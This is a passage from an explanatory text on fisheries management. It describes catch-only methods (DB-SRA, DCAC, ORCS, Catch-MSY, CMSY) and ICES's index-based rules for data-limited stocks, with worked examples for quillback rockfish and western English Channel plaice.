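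| Assumed depletion after ten years | B0 that fits (tonnes) | OFL (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4,450 | 178 |
| 0.4 | 4,900 | 392 |
| 0.8 | 8,760 | 1,400 |

All three histories fit the catches exactly. The discarded runs do provide a little information, since they rule out combinations of inputs under which the fish would have run out. How much information they provide depends on the stock. In *Estimates of Sustainable Yield for 50 Data-Poor Stocks in the Pacific Coast*, Dick and MacCall (2010) kept every run for quillback rockfish but only 8.6% of the runs for bronzespotted rockfish.

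In their draft, Dick and MacCall compared the results of both methods with full assessments of 28 west coast stocks, and concluded that the methods worked for stocks without highly erratic production of young fish. The comparison tested the equations more than the default rule, because Dick and MacCall centred each stock's assumed fall in biomass on the value from its full assessment, which a manager of an unassessed stock would not have.

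### What the Pacific council did with the two methods

The Pacific council's groundfish plan covers more than 90 species, and by 2010 only 30 had an assessment. For the rest, the council had based limits on average or maximum catches, or on a survey estimate of biomass multiplied by an assumed mortality rate. Dick and MacCall could not find records detailed enough to reproduce many of these limits. In April 2010 the council adopted their new estimates as part of the basis for its 2011 and 2012 limits. Depletion-based stock reduction analysis (DB-SRA) supplied the overfishing limits for 42 stocks, and depletion-corrected average catch (DCAC) supplied them for 8. Those 8 stocks used DCAC mostly because their catch records did not go back to the start of the fishery or because time was short.

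The council needed a depletion value for stocks whose depletion was unknown, so the scientists assumed that most of them were, on average, at 40% of B0, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For every species except flatfish, 40% is also the council's target. Dick and MacCall acknowledged that the calculation therefore shows what a stock can yield if past fishing has brought it to its target size. It cannot be used to identify an overfished stock, because it assumes that the stock is probably healthy.

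They also corrected for bias. When they ran DB-SRA on 31 assessed stocks, again assuming 40%, its yields were lower on average than those from the assessments, so they raised the median yields for unassessed stocks by roughly 80% for flatfish, 25% for other productive species and 5% for unproductive ones. The correction assumes that the assessments were right and that unassessed stocks resemble assessed ones.

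The council calculated the ABC by multiplying the median OFL by a fixed factor. Carruthers and colleagues list three factors, 69.4%, 83.4% and 91.3%. Each comes from placing a distribution of fixed width around the median and taking a percentile slightly below the 50th. The first two match the 40th and 45th percentiles of a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.44. The third matches the 45th percentile when that standard deviation is halved to 0.72.

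A standard deviation of 1.44 implies roughly a one in three chance that the true OFL is more than four times the estimate or less than a quarter of it. Despite this, the buffer is only 17%, because the council accepted a 45% chance of overfishing, and at that level even very large uncertainty lowers the limit only a little. The 45% is correct only if the median is correct, and the median depends on the assumed 40%.

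The default was meant to be temporary, and Dick and MacCall suggested using the results to decide which stocks to assess first. Progress was slow, and only 41 species in the plan had received any kind of assessment, according to the Northwest Fisheries Science Center's *Background Information Relevant to Data Moderate Assessments and to Comments or Questions* (2024).

### Quillback rockfish off California

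Dick and MacCall flagged quillback rockfish, among other stocks. They estimated an overfishing limit (OFL) of 15.0 tonnes for the whole US west coast and found that recent catches were more likely than not to exceed it. Scientists have since assessed the Californian part of the stock twice, and those assessments provide better evidence for checking the default.

California's share of the default is about 8.8 tonnes, which is all of the 6.3-tonne allowance south of 40°10′ N plus 28.7% of the 8.7-tonne allowance north of it. The percentage comes from the first of the two assessments, *Status of quillback rockfish (Sebastes maliger) in U.S. waters off the coast* (Langseth, Wetzel and colleagues, 2021). The second is *Status of the Quillback Rockfish in U.S. Waters off California in 2025* (Langseth, Monk and Coates, 2025), in a version marked as provisional and not yet reviewed. The table gives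 the long-term yield from each assessment at the fishing rate the council uses as a stand-in for FMSY.

| | Biomass in 2021, as a share of B0 | Long-term yield (tonnes a year) | OFL (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 default | Not estimated (40% assumed in 2010) | Not separately estimated | 8.8 |
| 2021 assessment | 14% | 8.4 | 2.1 (for 2023) |
| 2025 assessment | 42% | 11.2 | About 11 (for 2021) |

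Both assessments measure egg production instead of weight. The last OFL is a rough calculation from the catches and exploitation rates in the 2025 assessment.

The default and the 2021 assessment give nearly the same yield for a healthy stock, but the default's OFL is four times as high because the assessment estimated far fewer fish in the water. The default allowed severe overfishing if the 2021 assessment was right. If the 2025 assessment is right, the default was about 20% too low, which is reasonable for a method that used no survey.

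The 2021 assessment used only catches and fish lengths, with no abundance index, and its growth curve came largely from fish caught off Oregon and Washington. Langseth and colleagues warned that the growth rate was at the high end of published values and that estimating it inside the model would change the stock's status. The 2025 assessment added three abundance indices and ages from Californian fish. The 2021 assessment's 95% interval for the stock in 2021 was 5 to 25% of the unfished level, while the 2025 assessment's interval for the same year was 32 to 52%, so the two do not overlap. Such intervals only cover uncertainty within the chosen model, so a formal assessment can have a narrow interval and still be further off than a default.

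The error led NOAA Fisheries to declare quillback rockfish overfished on the basis of the 2021 assessment, the first such finding for a Pacific groundfish stock in over ten years. California's quillback catch fell from 19.2 tonnes in 2022 to 1.2 tonnes in 2024, and boats lost access to other species in the same waters. Saving Seafood, a trade news site, reports that state and federal managers relaxed the restrictions after new data showed a healthy population. It also reports that the affected fisheries had landed more than $150 million worth of fish in some years.

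Catches above the default limit were a useful warning, but nobody had to act on it. From 2015 to 2022, California's share of the quillback catch limit was about 6 tonnes a year, but catches ranged from 8.6 to 19.2 tonnes. The council managed quillback as part of a group of nearshore rockfish and checked catches only against the group's total limit. Even by the more optimistic 2025 assessment, fishing exceeded the target rate from 2017 to 2022, and the stock shrank from 50% of its unfished level in 2015 to 40% in 2023. Keeping quillback catches within the default limit would probably have prevented that decline.

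The assumed 40% turned out well for quillback in California, if the newer assessment holds up, and in Oregon, where the Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Stock Assessment Summary Quillback Rockfish* (2021) put the stock at 47%. But the council's scientists did not base the 40% on anything they knew about quillback. They would have assumed the same for widow rockfish if it had been unassessed in the mid-1990s, when that stock was at 20 to 33% of B0, and the resulting limit would have been too high.

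## Inferring stock status from catches: scoring tables and catch-only models

DCAC and DB-SRA both need the stock's depletion as an input, and the Pacific council's scientists mostly assumed 40%. Other scientists have tried to infer the state of the stock from the catch record, helped by general knowledge of the fish and the fishery. One group asked experts to score each stock on a list of attributes. Another used a computer to search for population histories that could have produced the catches.

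### The ORCS scoring table

In 2009, scientists who advise the US councils formed a working group on "only reliable catch stocks" (ORCS), meaning stocks for which catches are the only reliable data. Berkson, Barbieri and colleagues (2011), in *Calculating Acceptable Biological Catch for Stocks That Have Reliable Catch Data Only*, recommended DB-SRA where the catch record is complete, and DCAC where the record is incomplete and natural mortality is 0.2 or less. For most other stocks, they proposed their own scoring method. They thought the existing multiples of average catch lacked a solid technical basis and had been widely misused because of poor guidance.

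Experts give the stock 1, 2 or 3 points on each of nine attributes and take the average. They class the stock as lightly exploited if the average is below 1.5, heavily exploited if it is above 2.5, and moderately exploited otherwise. The OFL is a statistic of past catch, such as the mean, multiplied by 2.0 for lightly exploited stocks, 1.0 for moderately exploited stocks and 0.5 for heavily exploited stocks.

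The multipliers are better supported than the 1998 factors were. Berkson and colleagues used a production model with BMSY at 40% of B0. In that model, any stock between 19% and 65% of B0 can yield at least 80% of MSY, so stocks in a wide middle category can keep their current catch. For stocks between 5% and 20% of B0, catches have to fall to an average of 0.48 times their current level to reduce fishing to FMSY. For stocks between 66% and 90%, the yield could rise by an average factor of 1.98. These calculations all assume that the stock is steady at its current size.

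This example uses the ten-year catch record from the earlier sections, which has a mean of 680 tonnes. The findings in the table are invented.

| Attribute | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed stocks in the same fishery | Mostly moderately exploited | 2 |
| Habitat open to fishing | More than 75% | 3 |
| Schooling and other behaviour | Average risk of capture | 2 |
| Body shape | Average risk of capture | 2 |
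| Targeting | Boats actively target it | 3 |
| Natural mortality | Same as the main species | 2 |
| Occurrence in the catch | Not uncommon | 2 |
| Price | $1.50 a pound | 2 |
| Catch trend, if fishing effort is stable | Falling | 3 |

The average is 21 / 9, or 2.33, so the stock is moderately exploited and the OFL is 680 tonnes. The council then sets the ABC at a fraction of the OFL. Berkson and colleagues' examples range from 50% to 90%, with lower fractions for unproductive stocks under most options. At 75%, the ABC is 510 tonnes, the same as under the North Pacific's Tier 6, which uses no scoring.

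The category is right for the smaller of the two invented stocks behind this record, which ends the decade at about 32% of its unfished biomass. But its true OFL is 317 tonnes, less than half the calculated OFL, because part of the average catch came from depleting the stock. Berkson and colleagues advised using recent, lower catches when landings are falling. The mean catch over the last three years is 460 tonnes, which gives an ABC of 345 tonnes, still a little too high.

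The larger stock is almost unfished, and its catches fell because boats left. The experts would therefore leave the trend row blank. If their other answers are the same, the average is 18 / 8, or 2.25, and this stock also scores as moderately exploited. Its OFL is about 30 times that of the small stock.

### A test on 193 assessed stocks

Free, Jensen and colleagues (2017), in *The refined ORCS approach*, applied the South Atlantic council's fourteen-attribute version of the table to 193 stocks with full assessments. They treated a stock as heavily exploited if its biomass was below half of BMSY and lightly exploited if it was above 1.5 times BMSY. By that standard, 68 stocks were lightly exploited, 95 moderately and 30 heavily.

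The table rated 190 of the 193 stocks as moderately exploited, the middle category. It rated the other three as heavily exploited, which was correct for one of them, weakfish off the US Mid-Atlantic coast. In total, it classified 94 stocks correctly, one fewer than if it had rated every stock as moderately exploited. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.0001. Free and colleagues concluded that managers should not use the method.

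Averaging many scores tends to produce a middling result. With nine attributes, a stock needs at least five 3s to average above 2.5, even if it scores 2 on the rest. Some attributes also did not help tell stocks apart, since every stock had an "average" body shape and 98% had more than three quarters of their habitat open to fishing. The South Atlantic council had run into the same problem when it scored 20 stocks. All came out as moderately exploited, although experts believed they ranged from lightly to heavily exploited.

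The test was somewhat unfair to the original method, because Berkson and colleagues had expected experts to adjust the weights and cut-offs. But nobody can test a method that changes with each user, and narrower cut-offs would not fix the multipliers. Free and colleagues cite a 2013 simulation study by John Wiedenmann and others that found the multiplier for heavily exploited stocks too high even when the stock was in the correct category.

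### The refined version

Free and colleagues then dropped two of the attributes and used a machine-learning model to weight the other twelve. The model combines thousands of small decision trees. They trained it on 155 of the stocks and tested it on the other 38.

It classified 74% of the test stocks correctly, with a kappa of 0.56. It was right for 79% of moderately exploited stocks and 77% of lightly exploited ones. For heavily exploited stocks, where a mistake is most dangerous, it was right only 50% of the time, though that figure is based on just six stocks.

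Classifying all 37 test stocks with a catch series as moderately exploited would have been right 49% of the time. The refined method was right for 73% of them, the original table for 46% and Catch-MSY for 41%. None of the other catch-only methods in the comparison beat 49% either, although Catch-MSY's kappa of 0.15 was slightly better than chance.

Most of the improvement came from information other than the catch record. The price of the fish accounted for a third of the model's predictive weight, followed by the state of assessed stocks in the same fishery and how actively boats targeted the species. The recent trend in catches had little influence. In effect, the model uses market and management conditions to estimate how heavily people have probably fished a stock. This is sensible, but it may not carry over to unassessed stocks, because assessed fisheries tend to involve larger, slower-growing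 and more valuable fish, and their stocks are in better condition.

The same concern applies more strongly to the new multipliers. Free and colleagues compared past catches with the OFLs of 105 assessed stocks. For moderately exploited stocks, the best guide was the 25th percentile of the last ten years' catches, and the median OFL was 2.16 times this. They also tried lower multipliers to allow for misclassification. The highest set that kept the chance of overfishing below 50% in every category used 1.77 for moderately exploited stocks.

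For the ten-year record, the 25th percentile is 525 tonnes, so the OFL is about 930 tonnes. This is nearly three times the small stock's true OFL, even though the category is correct. The likely reason is that managers of assessed stocks have often held catches well below the OFL, so a multiple of the catch is safe for those stocks. An unrestrained fleet's past catches contain no such margin.

Lower multipliers don't fully solve the problem. The most cautious set that Free and colleagues tried still produced an overfishing limit (OFL) that was too high for four of 11 heavily exploited stocks, in one case by a factor of 3.4. Scientists in the Mid-Atlantic have nevertheless used the refined method to judge the status of chub mackerel and recommend an OFL.

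### Catch-MSY

Martell and Froese (2012), in *A simple method for estimating MSY from catch and resilience*, used the simple population model from the first section. A stock grows at a rate r towards a carrying capacity k, which is the same as B0, and MSY is r × k / 4. Their method, Catch-MSY, works as follows:

1. Choose a range for r from the species' resilience, as rated in the online database FishBase. A medium rating gives 0.2 to 1.
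2. Choose a range for k, by default from the largest yearly catch on record to 100 times that catch.
3. Assume a range for biomass in the first year and another for the final year, both as shares of k.
4. Draw a random pair of r and k and run the model forward, subtracting the recorded catches.
5. Discard the pair if the stock dies out, exceeds k or ends outside the assumed final range.
6. Repeat many times, for example 100,000, and take the geometric mean of MSY across the surviving pairs.

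The procedure resembles DB-SRA but needs less knowledge of the species. It can produce a usable MSY estimate from very wide ranges of r and k because the two offset each other. A small stock that grows quickly can supply the same catches as a large one that grows slowly, so the product of r and k varies less than either value alone.

The ten-year record shows this. All five stocks in the table start unfished and fit the catches exactly.

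| Growth rate (r) | Final depletion | k (tonnes) | MSY (tonnes) | OFL (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 6,950 | 348 | 278 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4,900 | 490 | 392 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3,115 | 623 | 498 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 4,450 | 445 | 178 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 8,760 | 876 | 1,400 |

A fourfold change in r changes MSY by a factor of only 1.8. Raising the final depletion from 0.2 to 0.4 increases MSY by 10% but more than doubles the OFL. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 doubles MSY and increases the OFL nearly eightfold.

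Martell and Froese compared their MSY estimates with those from full assessments of 146 stocks. For 48 stocks in the northeast Atlantic, the two sets of estimates shared 98.6% of their variation on a log scale, and the error ranges overlapped for 42. The other 98 stocks came from around the world, and the default settings failed for about ten of them, including some so lightly fished that the largest catch was only 2 to 30% of the assessed MSY. Most of the remaining estimates were 0.5 to 1.5 times the assessed value.

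The 98.6% is less impressive than it looks because the northeast Atlantic stocks ranged from 1,000 to 12 million tonnes of spawning fish. Over such a range, almost any number that scales with the catch would track MSY closely. The comparison for the global stocks is more informative. An error of up to 50% is tolerable for a method that needs no survey, but it is large enough that the estimates need a buffer.

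#### Why a good MSY is not enough

As the first section showed, a catch limit set at MSY is dangerous for a stock below BMSY, even if the estimate of MSY is perfect. The small stock's MSY is exactly 500 tonnes, yet a fixed limit of 500 tonnes would wipe it out in the tenth year.

Martell and Froese were aware of this. They recommended setting the catch at the lower end of the MSY range, and only if the stock seems to be above half of k. Otherwise, managers should cut catches strongly until there are signs of recovery. One of their warning signs is past catches above MSY. It would work here because the fleet took more than 500 tonnes in seven of the ten years. The other signs, such as falling catch rates or a shortage of large fish, need data beyond the catch record.

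### How much the assumed depletion decides

By default, Catch-MSY sets the final biomass range from the ratio of the last catch to the largest one. If the ratio is more than half, the method assumes the stock is at 30 to 70% of k, and otherwise at 1 to 40%. The last catch in the ten-year record is 46% of the largest, so the second range applies. That range includes the true value for the small stock but excludes the true value for the large one, which is about 97%. If the fleet had landed 510 tonnes in the final year instead of 460, the range would have been 30 to 70% for both.

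Martell and Froese wrote that "these depletion levels are assumptions about the current state of the stock". They advised against using the defaults for serious assessments, and against using the method at all for very lightly fished stocks. The second restriction excludes the large stock, whose biggest catch was a fifth of its MSY. But someone who has only the landings can't tell which of the two stocks they have.

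It is very tempting to use such methods to estimate status, because so many stocks lack an assessment. Researchers adapted Catch-MSY to estimate B/BMSY, the ratio of current biomass to BMSY, and in 2017 Rainer Froese and others developed a successor, CMSY.

#### Tests of status

*Blood from a stone* (Free, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 catch-only methods on 135 assessed stocks and 5,491 simulated ones. The methods' median errors in B/BMSY ranged from 32% to 60%. In similar simulations, assessments that used the ages and lengths of fish were off by 9 to 16% with the best data and 7 to 33% with poorer data.

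Most of the methods were also poor at sorting stocks into the three exploitation categories. The refined ORCS method did well on the assessed stocks, and a combination of four catch-only methods did fairly well on the simulated ones, but both were tested on the data used to train them. The original Catch-MSY tended to produce two separate clusters of B/BMSY estimates, as expected from a method with only two default ranges for final biomass.

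Free and colleagues also described errors in older methods. Studies that counted a stock as collapsed once its catch fell below 10% of its peak estimated that 24 to 36% of the world's fisheries had collapsed, while studies using biomass estimates put the share at 8 to 14%. The gap may be partly because assessed stocks are in better condition, but catches also fall for reasons other than depletion, such as new regulations, fuel prices and civil war.

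*Artefact and Artifice* (2022), by researchers at Imperial College London, FAO and the European Commission, later measured how much the catches themselves contribute. The researchers used 85 assessed stocks to compare a population model set up to imitate CMSY with the depletion rule alone, without running the catches through a model.

The researchers scored each approach on how well it ranked stocks above BMSY ahead of stocks below it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The depletion rule alone and the full catch-only model both scored about 0.65. With the default rule, the model also classified every stock as below BMSY. Adding an abundance index raised the score to between 0.76 and 0.80. The researchers built that index from the assessments themselves, so an index from a real survey would probably score lower. The catch-only model could not distinguish stocks fished above FMSY from those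 fished below it, even when the researchers gave it the correct final depletion.

#### The developers' reply

CMSY replaced the two default biomass ranges with six. For example, it assumes that biomass is 40 to 80% of k if the recent catch is more than 80% of the peak, and 1 to 10% if the catch is under 5% of the peak. CMSY also selects the most probable pairs of r and k differently, to counter a tendency to overestimate how productive a stock is when it is very small. Its developers recommended using the catch-based ranges cautiously, and only where there is no expert knowledge or other estimate of depletion.

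These changes helped in some situations. In the 2020 tests, CMSY was among the better methods for stocks under steadily increasing fishing. But the 2022 study, which used the six-range rule, found that running the model added almost nothing to the rule. It also cites a 2021 comparison on stocks assessed by ICES, in which CMSY did poorly with its default ranges and improved with better information on biomass. This supports the developers' advice to use expert knowledge, but it also means the quality of the estimate depends on what people already know about the stock.

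The best remaining defence of catch-only models is that tests on assessed stocks may underrate them. Managers restrict catches of most assessed stocks, so those catches reveal less about the fish than they would in an unregulated fishery. The models might therefore do better on unassessed stocks, where people need them. This is hard to check, because those stocks have no assessments to compare the results with.

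### What happens once the limit binds

That defence also fails once managers use the result. If they cut the catch, the ratio of recent to peak catch falls, and the rule then gives a lower estimate of stock size.

Suppose managers limit catches from the small stock to 300 tonnes a year, and over ten years the stock recovers from 32% of B0 to about 67%. Recent catches are now 30% of the peak, so the CMSY rule assumes that the stock is at 1 to 30% of k, compared with 1 to 40% before the cut. A manager who trusted the new range would keep the limit low or cut it again, and the next update would not raise the range.

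Catch-only models therefore can't serve as feedback rules unless someone supplies new information about depletion each time. They can still support a cautious one-off limit. Walsh (2018) simulated rules that restricted fishing effort based on catch-only estimates. According to Free and colleagues' summary, cautious versions left stocks in better condition than no management would have, but yielded substantially less catch than better knowledge of the stock would have allowed.

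Free and colleagues recommended using catch-only methods temporarily while managers collect other data, such as the sizes or ages of the fish landed. The first improvement need not be expensive. *Artefact and Artifice* reports that its population model can use an abundance index with as few as two yearly observations.

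## Western English Channel plaice: adjusting the last limit with a survey index

Managers who have a regular survey can do without a catch-only model and adjust the last limit with the survey index instead. ICES has used rules of this kind since 2012. It now has three main versions, and its scientists demonstrate all three on plaice, a flatfish, in the western English Channel. (ICES only recommends catches. Governments then set the legal limits.)

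### Six categories of stock

ICES first sorts stocks by what scientists know about them. The definitions below come from ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022).

| Category | What scientists have | Usual basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full assessment with a forecast | FMSY, lowered if the stock is small |
| 2 | A production model, or an assessment good enough only for trends | A cautious percentile of the forecast catch |
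| 3 | A survey or other index that shows trends reliably | The last advice adjusted by the index, or a fraction of the index |
| 4 | A catch record good enough to approximate MSY or, for Norway lobster, densities borrowed from similar grounds | Past catches or borrowed data |
| 5 | Landings only, or a short catch record | The last advice, with a 20% cut at intervals |
| 6 | Negligible landings, or small amounts of bycatch | As for category 5, or no catch |

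Category 4 contains almost no stocks other than Norway lobster. The category's only fish stock with new advice in 2022 was a pollack stock, whose limit came from DCAC. ICES moved that stock to category 2 the following year. These details come from Amorim, Balestri and colleagues (2023), *Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history traits*, a report from WKLIFE, the workshop series where scientists develop and test ICES's data-limited rules.

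### Two years over three

The 2012 rule for category 3 stocks was

new advice = last advice × (mean index of the last two years / mean index of the three years before)

ICES let this ratio change the advice by at most 20% in either direction. If the stock was in poor or unknown condition, ICES usually cut the result by a further 20%, a reduction called the precautionary buffer. The advice could therefore fall by up to 36% in one step (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) but rise by at most 20%.

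ICES had tested the old rule in simulations and found it generally appropriate, but still replaced it. In its 2022 guidelines for the new methods, ICES described a move from the precautionary approach, which aims to keep stocks out of danger, towards the MSY approach, which also aims for a high long-term catch. The old rule is poorly suited to achieving a high long-term catch because it has no target. For example, the invented stock from the first section is steady at 27,600 tonnes under a catch of 8,000, so its index ratio is 1 and the rule repeats the 8,000 every year, although the OFL is about 5,500. A precautionary cut to 6,400 would let the stock grow, but the index would then rise and the rule would start to raise the limit again.

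The ratio also exaggerates lasting changes. Its two averages are centred two and a half years apart, so applying it every year counts each lasting change in the index about two and a half times, unless the 20% cap limits the adjustment. Applying it every other year, as ICES now does, reduces this to about one and a quarter times.

ICES phased in the new methods over several years, starting in 2021. Scientists must first try to fit a production model, which would put the stock in category 2. They use the index rules if the model is unsuitable.

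### The rfb rule

The main replacement keeps the old ratio and adds three terms:

new advice = last advice × r × f × b × m

Fischer (2025), in *cat3advice*, the manual for software that applies the rules, works through each term with plaice data up to 2021.

The index trend, r, is the same two-over-three ratio as before. (It is not the growth rate r in the population model.) The plaice survey caught an average of 0.81 kg an hour in 2020 and 2021, compared with 1.10 in the three years before, so r is 0.74.

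The second term, f, uses fish length to judge fishing pressure. Heavy fishing leaves few fish alive long enough to grow large, so the average length in the catch falls. Scientists divide that average by a reference length, the one they would expect if boats were fishing at roughly FMSY:

reference length = 0.75 × length at first capture + 0.25 × maximum length

Length at first capture is the smallest size class with at least half as many fish as the most common class. Scientists leave out smaller fish because the nets catch too few of them to give a fair sample. A length at first capture of 264 mm and a maximum length of 585 mm give a reference length of 344 mm. The average length in 2021 was 319 mm, so f is 0.93.

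This term supplies the target that the old rule lacked, but the target assumes that natural mortality (M) has a fixed ratio to the growth rate of individual fish and that FMSY equals M. The second assumption is a rule of thumb that was very inaccurate for some of the species simulated by Carruthers and colleagues. If a stock's true FMSY were well below M, the reference length would be too short and the rule would allow overfishing.

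The biomass safeguard, b, is 1 when the latest index is above a trigger, which by default is 1.4 times the lowest index on record. Below the trigger, b is the index divided by the trigger. The lowest index for plaice was 0.28, in 2007, so the trigger is 0.39. The 2021 index was 1.03, so b is 1.

Finally, m is a precautionary multiplier, 0.95 for species whose individuals grow slowly and 0.90 for those that grow somewhat faster. The plaice example uses 0.95.

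| Step | Calculation | Advice (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Last advice, for 2022 | | 1,742 |
| Index trend, r | × 0.74 | 1,287 |
| Fish length, f | × 0.93 | 1,193 |
| Biomass safeguard, b | × 1 | 1,193 |
| Multiplier, m | × 0.95 | 1,134 |
| Limit on change | No less than 70% of 1,742 | 1,219 |

(Fischer multiplies the unrounded values.) The rule allows the advice to rise by at most 20% or fall by at most 30%. The calculation gave a 35% cut, so the cut was limited to 30%, which set the advice at 1,219 tonnes a year for 2023 and 2024. The old rule would have given 1,394 tonnes without the precautionary buffer and 1,115 with it.

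The reference length and the trigger must stay fixed after the first year, because otherwise new data could change the target as well as the measurement. ICES's herring scientists found at least two stocks whose reference lengths changed every year, and asked for clarification. The third version of the guidelines, from early 2025, addressed this, according to Amaro, Andrade Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) in *Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history traits*, the report of the fourteenth WKLIFE workshop.

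#### When the limit on change does not apply

The limit on change protects the fleet from abrupt swings in the catch limit, some of which only reflect survey noise. But a stock below its trigger may need a much larger cut, so the rule drops the limit on change whenever b is below 1.

If the 2021 plaice index had been 0.30 instead of 1.03, r would have been 0.41, b would have been 0.76, and the calculated advice would have been 479 tonnes. If the 30% limit still applied, boats could have taken 1,219 tonnes, about two and a half times as much, from a stock close to its lowest recorded level.

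However, dropping the limit all at once makes the advice fall sharply at the trigger. The plaice advice would be 1,219 tonnes with an index of 0.40, just above the trigger, but 685 tonnes with an index of 0.39, just below it. No survey can measure a stock precisely enough to justify that difference. Below the trigger, the limit on increases is dropped too, so one high survey result can raise the advice by more than 20%.

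#### Why m does not shrink the advice every time

A 5% cut every two years would remove 40% of the catch in twenty years. The rfb rule avoids this because m acts together with f:

f × m = average length / (reference length / m)

Multiplying the advice by 0.95 therefore has the same effect as raising the reference length for plaice from 344 mm to 362 mm. If the index is steady, the advice falls until the average length of fish in the catch reaches 362 mm. If the average goes above that, the advice can rise.

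#### Which catch to adjust

The rule normally starts from the last advice, which can be misleading if boats caught less than that. A cut that leaves the limit above the actual catch does nothing to protect the fish. ICES advised 3,648 tonnes of plaice for 2019, but the fleet took 2,091. For 2021 it advised 2,177 tonnes, and the fleet took 1,615.

If recent catches differ greatly from the last advice, the guidelines let scientists start from an average of those catches instead. For plaice, the three-year average was 1,865 tonnes, slightly above the last advice, so switching to it would not have helped. By 2022 the advice had fallen to 1,742 tonnes, close to the 1,724 tonnes the fleet caught that year. In 2023 the fleet caught 1,417 tonnes, 16% more than ICES had advised.

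### Without length data, or with a fixed harvest rate

The rb rule is for stocks with an index but no usable length data. It drops f and sets m at 0.5:

new advice = last advice × r × b × m

For plaice this gives 643 tonnes, which the limit on change again raises to 1,219. Here m does shrink the advice every time, because the rule has no target length for it to adjust. If the index stays level, the advice falls by 30% every two years, from 1,742 tonnes to 293 after five rounds. The index ratio would have to reach 2 just to keep the advice level. ICES calls this rule a "method of last resort" in its guidelines.

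The chr rule, short for constant harvest rate, ignores the last advice except when applying the limit on change:

new advice = latest index × target harvest rate × b × m

The harvest rate here is the catch in tonnes divided by the index in kg per hour. The target is the average harvest rate from past years in which the average fish was longer than the reference length. Scientists need length data only to set this target. By default, the multiplier m is 0.5 and the advice lasts one year. The multiplier's effect doesn't build up over time, because halving the advice each year is the same as aiming for half the harvest rate.

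This approach cannot supply a target for a stock that boats have overfished throughout its record, so the managers of such a stock need another source. The average length of plaice was below 344 mm in every year from 2014 to 2021, so no year qualified. To demonstrate the calculation, Fischer used a dummy reference of 330 mm, under which 2016 and 2019 qualify. The average harvest rate in those two years is 2,212, and 1.03 × 2,212 × 0.5 gives 1,138 tonnes, or 1,219 after the limit on change.

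The chr rule can, however, restart a fishery after a closure. The rfb and rb rules multiply the last advice, so once that is zero it stays at zero however many fish return. This happened with starry ray in the North Sea and nearby waters, where the advice was already zero when ICES first applied the rfb rule in 2023. Boats were catching several hundred tonnes a year, mostly as discards, so the guidelines would have allowed the rule to start from recent catches instead. The zero was intentional, since the EU and the UK prohibit fishing for the species. For other stocks, Amorim and colleagues tested restarting at half the average catch from years when the fish were long enough, and found no increase in risk on average.

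### How simulations set the multipliers

Simon Fischer and colleagues chose the multipliers using management strategy evaluation. They simulated 29 stocks, ranging from short-lived to long-lived, each with two fishing histories, one in which fishing pressure grew steadily and one in which it changed at random. They then applied each rule for 100 simulated years and repeated this hundreds of times.

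ICES calls a rule precautionary if the long-term chance of the stock falling below Blim is at most 5%. Blim is the stock size below which scientists expect the stock to produce fewer young. Small reductions in the catch limit were enough for the rfb rule to meet this standard, so m is 0.95 or 0.90.

The rb rule was much harder to tune. The multiplier that brought the risk down to 5% varied widely between stocks, and even between the two fishing histories of the same stock. For some stocks, no multiplier achieved this. The multiplier of 0.5 was a compromise, so it does not guarantee a 5% risk for any particular stock.

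In 2023, Amorim and colleagues considered a gentler value of 0.75 for species known to grow slowly. The workshop could not agree, doubted that more simulations would help, and kept 0.5. It preferred to collect length data, perhaps for only one year, and switch to another rule. This is a good argument for collecting the data, but stocks without the data remain under a rule that cuts catches heavily whether or not they need it.

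### A rule tuned to plaice

The general rfb rule no longer applies to plaice in the western English Channel. In 2024, scientists reviewed the stock and judged the data and assumptions too uncertain for a category 1 assessment. Instead, they built 14 simulated versions of it and used seven of them to tune a chr rule.

The tuned rule sets its target at 66% of the average harvest rate from 2003 to 2023, so it doesn't need years when the fish were long. It uses the average index of the last two years and assumes that half of the discarded fish survive. The largest change is to the trigger, which rises from 1.4 to 3.7 times the lowest index. The trigger is now 1.04, and the index was below that in every year from 2019 to 2023.

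Below the trigger, the index enters the calculation twice, once directly and once through b, so halving the index cuts the catch to a quarter. In Fischer's example, the index averages 0.72 for 2022 and 2023, so b is 0.69 and the rule allows 690 tonnes of dead fish. Adding the discards expected to survive gives 796 tonnes. ICES's published figures are somewhat higher. In June 2024, ICES's *Plaice (Pleuronectes platessa) in Division 7.e (western English Channel)* (2024) advised 927 tonnes for each of 2025 and 2026. The following June, ICES's *Plaice (Pleuronectes platessa) in Division 7.e (western English Channel)* (2025) replaced the 2026 figure with 872 tonnes.

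According to the plaice review, which Amaro and colleagues quote, the tuned rule produced higher catches in the simulations than both the rfb rule and ICES's standard rule for assessed stocks. The standard rule also did not fully meet the precautionary criterion. The comparison favours the tuned rule because the scientists tuned it on some of the same simulated stocks, but it also did better in their robustness tests. Tuning a rule for one stock takes a lot of work, so it cannot replace a default that has to cover dozens.

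### Stocks with only landings

The English Channel has a survey for sprat, a small, short-lived fish. ICES sets its advice there at 8.57% of the survey biomass. It estimated that biomass at 61,270 tonnes in 2023, which would give advice of about 5,250 tonnes for that year. For sprat in the Celtic Seas and west of Scotland, ICES has only landings data. It repeats its last advice and periodically applies the 20% precautionary buffer kept from the 2012 rules.

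Whether a cut is due depends first on what scientists know about the stock and how hard boats are fishing it, as ICES set out in 2022:

| Stock size and fishing pressure | Apply the 20% cut? |
|---|---|
| Either one judged poor | Yes |
| Both judged good | No |
| Fishing pressure good, stock size unknown | Yes, unless the index is rising consistently or its recent ratio is above 1.5 |
| Stock size good, fishing pressure unknown | Yes, unless fishing effort is stable or consistently falling |
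| Both unknown | Yes, unless the index meets its condition and effort meets its own |

A trend counts as consistent here if it passes a statistical test on the last ten years of data. A stock with only landings data is in the bottom row and has no index, so it cannot qualify for the exception.

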